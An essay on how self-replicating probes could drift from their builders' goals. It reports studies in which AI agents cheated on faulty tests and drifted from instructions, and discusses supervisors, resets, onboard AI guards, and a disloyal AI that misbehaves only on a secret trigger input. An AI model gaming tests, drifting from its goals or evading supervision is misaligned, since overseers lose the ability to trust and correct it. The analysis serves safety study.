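Copies of the blueprint are more likely to share an error when one machine writes them all. If a factory's copier misreads a bit and writes the mistake into five new memories, a majority vote among them won't detect it. Error-correcting codes have the same weakness. If a circuit corrupts the blueprint between decoding and re-encoding, the new code blocks will be valid but contain the wrong data. A copier could avoid this by duplicating the encoded blocks directly, much as von Neumann's copier duplicates the blueprint without carrying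 out its instructions. A checksum inherited from the original would catch most remaining mistakes, so an error would usually survive only if the copier and the check both failed.

Some faults can defeat voting by changing the circuits that vote. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a 2005 analysis by Sterpone and Violante of reprogrammable chips, which store their wiring plan in memory. Up to 13% of radiation-induced bit flips could go uncorrected despite triple voting, because a flip in that memory can alter the circuit itself. Putting the copies on separate chips would reduce this risk.

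Identical copies also share their designers' mistakes. The Space Shuttle had four computers working together and a fifth with independently written software, so a programming error in the first four would not necessarily affect the backup. Probes could similarly carry two independently designed control programs. A dangerous action would then require the same mistake in both programs, or a mistake in one and another in the mechanism that chose between them.

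Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original blueprint. To fix such a mistake by radio, the builders need a way to replace the blueprint and its reference number, and a fault in that procedure could let a mutation in. They could require every replacement to carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A random change would then also have to pass the signature check.

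At its destination, a probe could store copies of the blueprint in several orbits. Probes in neighbouring star systems could also compare their reference numbers by radio. Each number is only 256 bits long, but a question and answer over five light years would take ten years. The comparison would reveal an altered blueprint only if the probe carrying it computed the number from that blueprint and reported the result accurately.

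### Faults in the checker

A mutation that disables the checker would let later mutations pass. But the parent can check the new blueprint, including the instructions for the checker, before it launches the probe. The mutation can get through only if the parent's own checker is already broken and approves everything. A broken checker that rejected everything would end the lineage.

Suppose a fabrication error makes one checker in a million approve everything. With three copies of the blueprint, one probe in 330,000 has a wrong bit when it makes a copy. If the two faults are independent, they should coincide about 0.3 times in the roughly 10^11 copyings needed to fill the Galaxy. If the checker's instructions take up a millionth of the blueprint, the chance that at least one lineage in the Galaxy inherits a faulty checker this way is about one in 3 million, even if every error in those instructions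 makes the checker approve everything.

A second checker of a different design would reduce the chance much further. Two checkers made with the same faulty tool might not help at all, because both could have the same defect. Builders would therefore need to vary the parts and production methods as well as the software.

### Lineages that skip the checks

Checking the blueprint for errors takes time, and selection at the leading edge favours lineages that save time. A lineage that stopped checking would gain an advantage as long as the harm from its extra errors did not outweigh the benefit of the time it saved.

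For stored data, the time saved is tiny. A computer that reads a billion bits a second needs about 83 minutes to read five copies of the blueprint in the example. Skipping this once in a 200-year generation saves less than a millionth of the time. Over 10,000 generations, or two million years, the lineage would gain about a year and a half. By the earlier test, which multiplies a handicap by the number of generations, selection would hardly act on this difference.

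In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a commenter called Trammell asked Finnveden whether keeping 25 copies, which uses 96% of storage for redundancy, would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against competitors. Finnveden replied that it would take a lot of storage to do this for all data but little for a few crucial files. Errors might also split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united rival could defeat, so even competitors that didn't care about preserving their values would have reason to prevent errors.

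Inspecting physical parts could slow reproduction far more. If testing added two years to each 200-year generation, a lineage that skipped it would have generations about 1% shorter. Over 10,000 generations that would be a strong advantage, unless bad parts caused enough delays or failures to cancel it. Selection would act most strongly against tests that take a long time and rarely find a fault that slows reproduction.

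Losing repair can also help a lineage by raising its mutation rate, as cancer shows. According to Ellery, selection among cancer cells favours those that have lost repair mechanisms, and certain defects raise mutation rates a hundred to a thousand times. Most of the extra mutations are probably useless or harmful, but a useful one may arise sooner. A probe lineage could benefit in this way only if an error had already passed the existing checks, switched off part of the repair system and left the probe able to reproduce. If the error switched off all repair, the 1,000 flips per interval in the example would probably destroy the lineage before a useful mutation arose.

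A backup can also disappear without any gain in speed. If the codes catch nearly every error, a checksum may have none left to catch for thousands of generations, and selection can then preserve it no better than it can preserve Shulman's postponed goals. The codes therefore have to protect the checksum's instructions along with everything else.

### Flaws in built parts

Yudkowsky, like Kowald after him, acknowledged that assembly errors might reproduce themselves even if the stored instructions never changed. He called such errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. His example is a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom while building another arm, and the new arm then makes the same mistake.

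He doubted that such errors would improve reproduction much. In his example, an error cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million. Over 10,000 generations, this would increase the faulty lineage's relative numbers by only about 0.01%. But the example assumes a machine built atom by atom, and a factory that makes and tests large parts could save far more time by leaving something out.

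If a gauge becomes less sensitive and passes parts it should reject, the factory finishes sooner because it remakes fewer parts. The factory may also accept an equally insensitive gauge for the next factory, so the fault and its advantage can pass to the copies without any change to the blueprint. For this to continue, the test used to check the gauge has to miss the defect, the next factory has to reproduce it, and the bad parts must not cause enough failures to cancel the time saved. One worn tool can cause several of these faults, so they are much less independent than random bit flips.

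As with worn tools, the defence is to measure against something that does not wear out. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* points out that the speed of light defines the metre and a frequency of caesium atoms defines the second, so a factory could make new standards without copying its parent's. A good standard reveals a faulty gauge only if the factory compares the two, so builders would have to make that step difficult to skip. For example, they could have two separately built instruments test each new gauge and prevent the new factory from starting unless both agree.

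## How exact copies could come to hold different goals

Two probes can carry identical blueprints and still end up working against each other. Error-correcting codes keep a probe's memory as the probe last wrote it, and voting among processors keeps its calculations correct. But a probe that can learn will rewrite part of its memory as it works, and the codes then preserve the new version just as well as the old one. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction does not protect against changes that result from processing data correctly.

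A probe has to learn in order to cope with unfamiliar star systems. How its mind stores its goals determines whether they change as it learns.

### A goal in its own file

In the simplest case, the goal is a separate file, such as a formula that scores possible outcomes. The rest of the mind learns to predict each action's outcome, and the probe takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Nothing the probe learns alters the formula, so the builders only have to protect the file, which error correction can do.

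Some problems remain even then. The formula refers to things in the world, and the part of the mind that recognises those things keeps learning. The probe might also develop habits that let it act without consulting the formula, which would then be intact but useless. Robin Hanson thought in 2018 that AIs with small, insulated and redundantly stored values might drift much less than people do, but that competition and shifts in influence would still change which values prevail. Brian Tomasik quotes the passage in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*

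Nobody knows whether a mind able to run a factory can store its goals separately from what it learns. Human minds apparently do not. Finnveden and colleagues describe human values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If a probe's mind works the same way, learning to judge ore could also slightly change what the probe cares about.

### Different stars, different lessons

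Suppose the builders want their probes to study planets, and to make copies so that the fleet can study more of them. One probe reaches a star with rich asteroids, finishes its copies in 50 years and spends the next century exploring. Another reaches a poor system and struggles for 300 years to collect enough metal. All the second probe's successes come from putting mining first, so its habits of favouring mining grow stronger, and it may come to treat mining as worthwhile in itself. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, calls this kind of change intrinsification.

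People's goals also change with their circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues list hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments among the causes, and suggest that evolution favoured this flexibility because it helped our ancestors reproduce. AI developers who understood how training forms goals could build probes without much of it. The probes would still have to learn, though, and two of them might reach different conclusions just from learning the same facts in a different order.

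A probe's learning affects its descendants only if the probe passes it on. If its factory copies the original blueprint, each new probe starts with the mind the builders designed and none of its parent's experience. Builders may want to keep that experience, since it could save the new probes years of trial and error. But if the parent copies its current mind instead, any change that learning has made to its goals is passed on as a mutation. A checksum of the original cannot detect this mutation, because the learned part of the mind will differ from the original anyway.

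Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation's experience changes the weight a probe gives to exploring, rather than copying itself, by a random amount, typically 0.1 percentage points. If probes inherit these changes, two lineages will typically differ by about 3 points after 500 generations and 14 points after 10,000. If each new probe starts with the original mind instead, the typical difference stays at about 0.14 points. Random shifts partly cancel out, but a shift of 0.1 points in the same direction every generation would add up to 50 points after 500 generations. Selection could cause such a steady shift, because lineages that drift towards copying leave more copies.

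Parents could also pass on written summaries instead of whole minds, but these can change too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mild preference that grows stronger each time an AI rewrites its notes. Over several generations, a remark that icy moons are usually worth a visit might become an order to visit every icy moon before doing anything else.

### The same words for different things

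A goal is defined using concepts, and their meaning can shift as a probe learns more. Finnveden and colleagues consider this especially hard to deal with. They connect it to what the researcher de Blanc in 2011 called an ontological crisis, which happens when an AI replaces the picture of the world in which its goal made sense.

In Carl Shulman's scenario, the probes wait until they have claimed the last star before pursuing their real purpose, which is to support good lives. By then one lineage may have found chemical systems that copy themselves but feel nothing, while another may have spent a million years among software minds. If the two lineages now disagree about what counts as a life, they will use their stars differently, even though both are still trying to follow the original instruction.

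Neither copy has obviously made a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest signs that an AI's values have drifted instead of responding sensibly to new information. Its wishes may contradict something the original version stated clearly. The original, after hearing a fair summary of its successor's reasoning, may be confident that the successor has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Or the successor's verdict may depend on things the successor itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. They warn that a good decision can easily sound terrible in a summary that leaves something out, so the original should reject its successor only when it is very sure.

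### Redesigning the mind

Probes might also redesign their own minds or those of their copies, but they would have a strong reason to keep their goals when doing so. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. It will resist being changed to enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now wants to protect.

A redesign could change a probe's goal by accident. In another passage that Tomasik quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI is bound to go wrong over a billion successive modifications if each carries an independent risk. Even a one-in-a-million risk per modification would leave it practically no chance of keeping its goal. For a 99% chance, it would have to reduce the risk to about one in 100 billion. A lineage that redesigned itself only once per generation, for 10,000 generations, would have the same 99% chance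 with a risk of one in a million per redesign. Even then, a 1% failure rate in a fleet of 100 billion probes would leave a billion with altered goals.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI prove that each change preserves its goal, so that the risk no longer recurs with every change. Tomasik doubts that this will be possible for AIs that learn in ways nobody can interpret, and notes that a less intelligent mind may be unable to check a more intelligent one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new version only slightly more capable than the last and having many older versions test it. Another option is to stop improving the design altogether. But competition between lineages might leave too little time for either precaution.

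### Goals that say "this probe"

Identical copies can also conflict from the start, before learning anything. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly about the person who has them, so digital copies of one human brain might quarrel because each would want its own happiness.

Exact copies could also come to hold different goals if their blueprint contained the instruction "keep this probe working", because "this probe" refers to a different machine in each copy. Two copies that need the same scarce part then have conflicting interests, and one may become a predator and dismantle the other without any mutation. Both would pass every checksum, and a comparison by radio would find no difference between them. The instruction "protect your home star" would cause the same problem once the copies had settled at different stars.

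Builders can prevent exact copies from coming to hold different goals by stating goals in terms of the whole fleet, such as "keep as many probes working as possible". The probes might still disagree about how to do it, since they have different information, but they would want the same result. A probe needs to look after itself to survive a long flight, so the builders would have to ensure that it does so only for the sake of the shared goal.

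### What tests of present AI agents show

Experiments with today's AI agents confirm that what a model reads can pull it away from its instructions. Arike and colleagues had four language models manage a simulated investment fund, told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then sent them news and emails that favoured the opposite aim. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), but all four drifted to some extent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resisted this pressure almost completely, but many of them kept drifting the same way when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) names three likely causes of drift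 in programming agents: a clash between the instructions and the model's own values, pressure from others, and a long accumulated history.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. All of the agents ran on the same unchanged model, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting afresh removed most of the effect. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in 84 trials. These results provide little evidence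 about a mature system built to keep its goals for millions of years, because the tasks were short and artificial, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the agents could consult a trusted earlier version of itself.

### Asking an earlier version

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AIs may drift, and ask how an institution run by AIs could keep its goals anyway. They suggest storing an unchanged copy of the original mind. When a difficult question came up, the institution would start that copy, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a decision. Since any briefing might influence the answer, the institution could start several copies, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the question.

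The AIs doing everyday work would return to a well-tested state as often as possible. Those whose work requires long experience could not do this as often, so less-exposed copies would supervise them. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block disastrous ones. They could also inspect the other AIs' internal computations for signs of a changed goal, without having to hear the argument that changed it, which might change the supervisors too.

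Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of 11 copies has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 votes. Voting does not help if the same argument misleads them all. To prevent this, an institution could avoid such arguments, and in the extreme case give up philosophy or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent.

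Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, seem to contradict this. They argue that a society of AIs cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe. In their model, the agents produce text and then retrain only on a sample of it. If I(t) is the information that the society's state at round t contains about the original safety standard, then in isolation

I(t + 1) ≤ I(t).

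A system that trains on its own output can lose rare behaviours through sampling. A behaviour that appears in one output out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and then nothing in the training data maintains it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem in practice, where agents trained on their own output began to carry out harmful instructions they had previously refused.

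For probes, this is a good argument against training each generation on records of the last one's behaviour. Such records would contain no examples of what to do after claiming the last free star, because no probe would have done it yet. But the inequality also allows I(t) to stay constant, as it would in a society that stores the original mind and keeps consulting it. Wang and colleagues do not include such a copy in their model.

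### When advice takes centuries

Where communication allows, Finnveden and colleagues would have a central authority interpret a complex goal. The authority could put great effort into getting each answer right, and other AIs would only have to want to follow it and ask when in doubt. The researchers fear that if every part of the institution interpreted the goal for itself, the parts might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict.

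A probe 1,000 light years away would wait ten generations for a ruling from home. It could not suspend its work for that long, and selection at the leading edge of the expansion would favour lineages that did not ask. Central advice would still be useful for questions that are not urgent. If the expansion lasts two million years, even a reply that takes 100,000 years could arrive in time to settle what the probes should do at the end.

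For anything more urgent, each probe would have to carry the original mind. Local resets, supervisors and votes among local copies work equally well at any distance. Neighbouring systems are also close enough to help.

Interstellar distances make it impossible to give everyone the same answer to a dilemma. Suppose the same dilemma arises at all 100 billion stars, and one group of judges in a million decides it differently from the rest. Then 100,000 systems would follow a different rule. These remain scattered exceptions if each generation restarts from the original mind with no record of the ruling. But if later judges treat the ruling as a precedent, it can shape each later decision until the lineages have little in common. Builders could reset each generation to keep judges from inheriting mistakes their predecessors may have made, but this would also erase what those predecessors had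 learned.

### The price of staying the same

A probe that is reset often loses some of its skill. It can keep a map of the asteroids and read it again after a reset, but it may lose the intuition it built up over decades of working with unreliable equipment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted mind that gives it a particular skill, and testing the result thoroughly. This suits skills that many probes need, but it is less practical for a problem that exists at only one star.

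Supervision also limits what a probe can invent. If a new engine takes 50 years of study to understand, a supervisor that hasn't studied it can reject the design or trust the inventor. It could also study the subject itself, but then it would no longer be less exposed than the inventor. Testing has a similar limit, because simulating two centuries of experience in detail would take a great deal of computing.

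Formation Research, an organisation that studies how undesirable arrangements could become permanent, proposes forced restarts for the opposite purpose, to give others a chance to end an AI's control. It expects this chance to arise because an AI restarted with its old goals would be "out of alignment with the state of the world". A probe lineage that reset itself too often could be at the same disadvantage against one that kept learning. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this problem by assuming an institution with no serious rivals.

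They also warn that resetting or testing a mind in these ways could be seriously wrong if the mind matters morally. Builders who agreed with Barrow and Tipler that an intelligent probe is a person would have to reject many of these methods.

### Selection inside a single machine

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry believe that correction must eventually fail for any AI that maintains itself. They argue that because hardware wears out, an AI that no longer depends on people has to make its own replacement parts, and these vary. Variants that do more to keep the machinery running and to get more parts like themselves built become more common. Even a single AI is therefore a population of parts on which selection can act.

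Ellen uses "code" to mean any lasting pattern in the hardware that affects the world, including tiny manufacturing irregularities that no program tracks. Comparing the software with a reference copy would miss these. The AI also creates new variants whenever it learns, and selection can put existing abilities to new uses. Ellen's analogy is the parasite *Toxoplasma*. A rat is vastly more capable than a few parasitic cells, but infection makes it attracted to the smell of cats, and when a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host.

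To stop this, a control system would have to sense what all the parts are doing, predict the consequences and correct the harmful ones. Ellen and Landry argue that it can never keep up, because it can track only a small share of the effects, and the parts keep changing as they interact with an unpredictable world. Selection will favour whatever the control system fails to correct. Over time, the AI will come to serve the needs of its own machinery, whatever goal it started with. Since machines need and tolerate conditions that would kill people, Ellen and Landry expect humans on Earth to go extinct.

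### Where the two sides disagree

One disputed premise is that variation in hardware passes reliably from old parts to new ones. Suppose a chance irregularity helps a chip survive and get replaced, so that chips with it leave 3% more successors than others. If the factory builds every chip from the same stored design, the successors will not inherit the irregularity or its advantage. For the irregularity to spread, more than about 97% of the successors must inherit it, because 1.03 × 0.97 is about 1. If only half do, the number of chips with the irregularity falls to about 0.1% of its initial value after ten rounds of replacement.

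Ellen and Landry could answer that a learning AI would revise its designs based on which parts lasted longest, and so copy useful accidents into the blueprint. That is plausible, and builders could prevent it only by restricting what the factory may learn. So their argument is much stronger for probes that redesign their parts than for probes with a fixed design.

The two sides also disagree about how much a supervisor has to understand. Ellen and Landry demand control over the combined effects of all the machinery. Finnveden and colleagues think it is enough to block catastrophic actions and return AIs to a trusted state before small deviations add up. They admit that some inputs are impossible to test in advance. For example, a disloyal AI could behave badly only when it sees the factors of a number too large for its testers to factorise. They would put an AI under supervision whenever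 such an input appeared, which works only if the supervisors notice the input.

Finnveden and colleagues consider whether something like a computer virus could arise without anyone designing it. They expect error correction to remove nearly all the copying mistakes such a virus would need. The AIs' different experiences would still produce some variation, but Finnveden and colleagues think resets would keep it small and supervisors could notice a self-copying fault. Ellen and Landry would reply that the most successful variants are those that supervisors don't notice, or that help the machinery so much that nobody wants to remove them.

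The timescale is also disputed. Ellen expects human extinction within at most a few hundred years of such an AI's arrival, and cites a trend in energy use. If that trend continued, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This projection extrapolates economic growth, and Ellen has not calculated a rate of selection. Without one, the argument cannot show whether machinery would escape correction within the two million years that probes might need to cross the Galaxy. Finnveden and colleagues have no measured rate of drift either, so their confidence rests on the number of separate safeguards that would all have to fail.

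### Whether goals settle before or after the launch

Tomasik finds it very unclear whether any civilisation will ever fix its goals permanently, and leans towards thinking it "pretty hard". Future AI may resemble an economy more than a single agent, with many parts pursuing their own ends and no overall goal that anyone could write down and protect. A programmer can also rewrite an AI's goals in a moment, whereas the similarity of human brains has probably kept some human values stable for a long time. Tomasik therefore expects AI to speed up goal drift unless there is a strong effort to prevent it.

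On the other hand, digital minds, unlike people, can copy themselves exactly and return to earlier states. Tomasik also compares stable goals to the hole on a golf course. A ball may roll around for a long time, but once it falls in, it stays until something knocks it out. Similarly, an agent's goals may change a great deal before it learns to preserve them, but after that it will probably go on preserving them.

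The comparison suggests that timing is crucial for a fleet of probes. If the builders work out how to preserve goals before the first launch, every copy starts with the same stable goals. If lineages work it out only after centuries of separate learning, each will preserve the goals it has by then, and error correction will make their differences permanent.

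## Agreements, policing and limits on reproduction

If lineages develop different goals, selection will favour whichever goals make probes copy themselves fastest. Builders could try to prevent this by binding every lineage to common rules, keeping colonists at home, having probes police one another, or limiting how often a probe can reproduce. Stars that are easy to defend would also help, because a lineage that nobody can displace does not have to copy itself as fast as the others.

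### Agreeing before anyone leaves

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how beings who value play, art and friendship could avoid losing out to competitors who only work and multiply. One option is to stop such competitors from arising. Bostrom thinks error correction could remove random mutations, but learning and new combinations of abilities could still produce such competitors, and some may exist from the start. The other option is to change the incentives, for example by taxing the competitors and subsidising everyone else.

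No local power can control the evolution of probes alone. If one star system taxes fast copying, it sends out fewer probes than neighbours that don't, and selection then acts between systems instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making order that can prevent serious challenges to itself across its whole domain. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a powerful machine or a moral code that people everywhere enforce. Bostrom adds in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

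A singleton could enforce its laws between stars by building them into its probes' goals. Every probe would have the goal of obeying the basic laws, one of which would require it to make only copies with that same goal. Checks on new copies would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would fall towards zero.

Suppose the chance that a lineage defects starts at 1 in 10,000 per generation and halves every 100 generations. Then 98.6% of lineages never defect, however long the expansion lasts. If the chance never falls, only 37% remain loyal after 10,000 generations. But even in the first case, a population of 100 billion probes would include 1.4 billion defectors, assuming they spread no faster than the rest. The checks would therefore have to be extremely good from the beginning. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone expansion until they were good enough.

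A civilisation can delay colonisation only while someone can stop others from leaving. Hanson argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the crucial era for coordination begins when competing groups first become able to colonise other stars. While the economy near home is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped ships can overtake a group that left without permission. Once progress slows, later ships lose this advantage. Long-range weapons also become less useful with distance, because the targets have time to move unpredictably.

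In the worked example for Hanson's earlier model, the dangers that force an expansion into short jumps also protect deserters from pursuit. Ships that never stop can gain on the front, but catching a front 100 light years ahead takes a flight of 174 light years, which only about one ship in 35 million survives. If the front is 1,000 light years ahead, it takes about 10^75 launches for one ship to arrive. Pursuers that stop to build more ships avoid these losses but move no faster than the front.

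In the extreme case Hanson describes, successful coordination would require a stable central government that lasted a million years, with every colonist working to keep its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self close to a standard personality. Expansion would be slow if all the colonists wanted it to be. Bostrom's built-in laws are an attempt to create such colonists, but learning and changing concepts pose the same problems for these laws as for any other goal.

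### Keeping everyone at home

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a future world government might ban colonisation beyond the distance it could control, because it could not trust distant colonists. He expects this government to manage overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values, and independent colonies could undo all of this. Including distant colonists in decisions as equals would slow those decisions enormously, and the government could not make the colonists wait for its approval.

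Within that distance, a ban limits both the number of generations and the number of places where a mutant could arise. But a single lasting failure can undo every earlier success. If the chance of an escape is one in a million each year, the ban has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 100 billion. Hanson's only candidates for having managed anything similar are the hypothetical aliens behind some UFO sightings, so there is no good evidence that it can be done.

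A ban also leaves the surrounding stars to others. Hanson expects expanding civilisations to meet in roughly a billion years, and one that had stayed home would then be at a great disadvantage. He suspects that people would discount such a distant danger. Discounting it might be reasonable for builders who worry mainly about mutation in their own probes.

### Neighbours as police

Once probes have spread, a central police force is useless because it would arrive too late. An article in Nautilus compares it to police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. Neighbouring probes could respond much sooner, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space, argues that they probably wouldn't. Punishing an aggressor uses up resources, and each neighbour might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others. Probes that still share the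 original goal would have less reason to do this, since they all want the same overall result.

In settled space, such neighbours might not need to attack. Suppose stars are five light years apart, probes fly at a twentieth of the speed of light, and a mutant colony starts building an unauthorised fleet that will take 100 years to finish. The nearest neighbours can see the work after five years. A ship sent at once would arrive five years after the fleet had left. But the fleet would take another 100 years to reach the neighbours, so they would have 195 years to prepare. If every star within reach is occupied and well defended, the mutant colony leaves no descendants.

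Policing works only against mutants that neighbours can recognise. Unusually early launches would be visible from another star, but a change to a goal that a probe has postponed would not be.

No one owns the stars beyond the leading edge, so no one there can turn a mutant away. If all colonies in the worked example had agreed to stay 350 years at each star, the descendants of a mutant that left after 272 years would be 300 light years ahead of the others after 10,000 years.

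Colonies beside the mutant could still stop it if they acted at once. In the example, a new colony needs 100 years to gather enough resources for a single probe, so a force that landed within a few decades would face a weak opponent. But each target is 100 light years away, and the neighbours would have to launch about 22,000 probes for one to arrive. If they missed that chance and tried to reach the mutant's next star directly, they would need 485 million probes for the 200-light-year flight. Police at the edge therefore have to notice a fast mutant quickly and be willing to race as hard as it does.

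Competition may produce some policing. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour "threads", groups of related colonists who occupy a continuous path from the interior to the front. They would keep out predators and avoid sending probes to the same star, and the most successful threads would gradually take over more of the front. But selection would favour threads that cooperated to go faster, whether or not they served the builders' goals.

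Armed probes that policed an expansion could also defect, by growing rapidly within a region they controlled. In a 2015 post reprinted in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of his writing, Hanson describes the same risk among probes that destroy every civilisation they find. He thinks this arrangement would be unstable, because some of the destroyers would eventually try such growth, and once one had succeeded, its rivals would have little chance of stopping it.

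### A guard on board

Forethought would avoid having to chase probes by putting a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman of the title, inside each one. The nightwatchman would have enough power to overrule everyone else in the colony. It would monitor large factories and new AIs, and it would block any launch that broke the rules against racing or did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman. In other matters, the colonists would govern themselves.

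Each colony has to have a guard from its founding. Forethought warns that colonies founded without one might outrun or overpower a guard sent later. The guard also has to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures across all settled systems is well below one. With 100 billion systems, the chance of failure in each system has to be well below one in 100 billion over the guard's whole life.

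Identical guards could all have the same bug, but using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Forethought treats this trade-off as unavoidable. As with control programs, builders could ease it by putting two different designs in every probe and requiring both to agree. If each design failed in one system in a million and the failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.1 systems across the Galaxy.

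Selection would work against the guards if surveillance delayed reproduction, just as it would work against slow inspections of parts. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off after probes had settled every reachable star. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### A limit on generations

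Builders could also make reproduction stop by itself. In 2022 Ellery proposed a counter modelled on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, and human cells in culture stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Ellery's machine would have a tail of blank memory cells attached to its blueprint. Before reproducing, it would physically remove one memory cell from its tail and give its copies tails of the same reduced length. When the tail ran out, the machine could no longer reproduce. An accident is less likely to replace a missing memory cell than to change a counter kept in software.

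If every machine makes r copies per generation and all of them keep reproducing, the population after i generations is at most

P = (1 + r)^i.

If each machine makes two copies, 13 generations give about 1.6 million machines. For 24 generations the formula gives 282 billion, whereas Ellery states 424 billion for filling the Galaxy. The larger figure equals the sum of the populations from the start through generation 24, which counts surviving machines again in each generation.

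Limiting the number of generations also limits how far the probes can spread. With the ten-light-year jumps Ellery assumes, 24 generations reach no farther than 240 light years. If there is one star for every cube of space five light years across, that region contains about 460,000 stars. A counter long enough for the 10,000 generations needed to cross the Galaxy would not usefully limit the number of probes, because the formula would allow more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe. A generation counter therefore suits a small region, or an expansion by a few very long jumps.

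Ellery relies on error-correcting codes to prevent mutation, but the counter would also help. If each generation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an inherited change, 0.24% of lineages change within 24 generations, compared with 63% within 10,000. A mutant that appears in generation 20 with its counter intact has four generations left, enough for at most 81 machines including itself. Selection also has little time to act, since a 3% advantage takes 24 generations to double a variant's relative numbers.

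Losing the counter brings no benefit until the other probes reach their copying limit. The mutant then has an enormous advantage, because its relatives can no longer reproduce and every star beyond them is free. Its descendants also inherit any other mutations it carries. If the chance of losing the counter is one in a billion per copy, the loss will happen about once in 2,000 expansions of 460,000 probes each, but about 100 times in a single expansion of 100 billion.

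Ellery identifies a weak point in the design. To give two copies tails of equal length, the machine needs a second counter that stops it after the second copy. If this counter breaks, the machine may go on reproducing, much as cancer cells do. Each copy should still have a shorter tail than its parent had at the start, so the number of generations stays limited unless the tail mechanism fails as well. But without a limit on copies per generation, the formula no longer gives a maximum population.

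As a last safeguard, Ellery would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts making a third copy of itself. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings. Ellery considered cutting the networks' connections instead, but worried that tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and restore some of them. The virus adds a layer of protection but doesn't remove the problem, because it needs its own trigger to work.

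### Treaties between lineages

Lineages that have already diverged might still agree not to race. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives an example of people reaching this kind of agreement without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

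Such agreements fail when the parties cannot verify one another's strength or trust one another's promises. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce a deal, but a flaw hidden in the machines could favour one side. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Powerful AIs might prove their intentions by sharing their code, but Assadi doubts this will work if they resemble today's neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their code.

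Distance makes cheating more attractive. A lineage 1,000 light years away could break an agreement for at least 2,000 years before any retaliation arrived, whereas neighbours five light years apart would notice a breach after five years. Treaties could therefore keep the peace between adjacent systems much better than they could restrain expansion at the leading edge, where a cheat gains new stars and moves farther from the other parties.

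### When defence is easier than attack

In his 1998 model, Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce a claim to an empty system, but in his 2008 chapter he expects even a moderately developed colony to defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. Long-range weapons might destroy the colony, but they would not give the attacker the colony's resources. If so, the first lineage to settle a system properly could keep it indefinitely.

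This would greatly weaken selection behind the edge. A faster lineage could still claim more empty stars but could not take over those that slower lineages held. The makeup of the interior would depend on which travellers left settlers behind. Suppose one type makes up 90% of the front but leaves settlers at one system in 1,000, while another makes up 10% and leaves them at one in ten. If all the settlers spread equally well afterwards, the second type ends up with about 92% of the interior.

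Hanson notes that selection at the edge weakly disfavours leaving settlers behind, so those that remain do so despite selection, and their behaviour could be almost arbitrary. They might keep the builders' goals or adopt ones nobody intended. Secure ownership also favours expanding first and pursuing other goals later, as in Carl Shulman's scenario, because a lineage that had stopped expanding would no longer need to match its rivals' military spending.

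However, the same advantage protects mutants from the original probes. Forethought points out that a system nobody can conquer could still harm others by racing for unclaimed stars, or by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows one. It could also create vast suffering within its own borders, and its neighbours might be unable to intervene.

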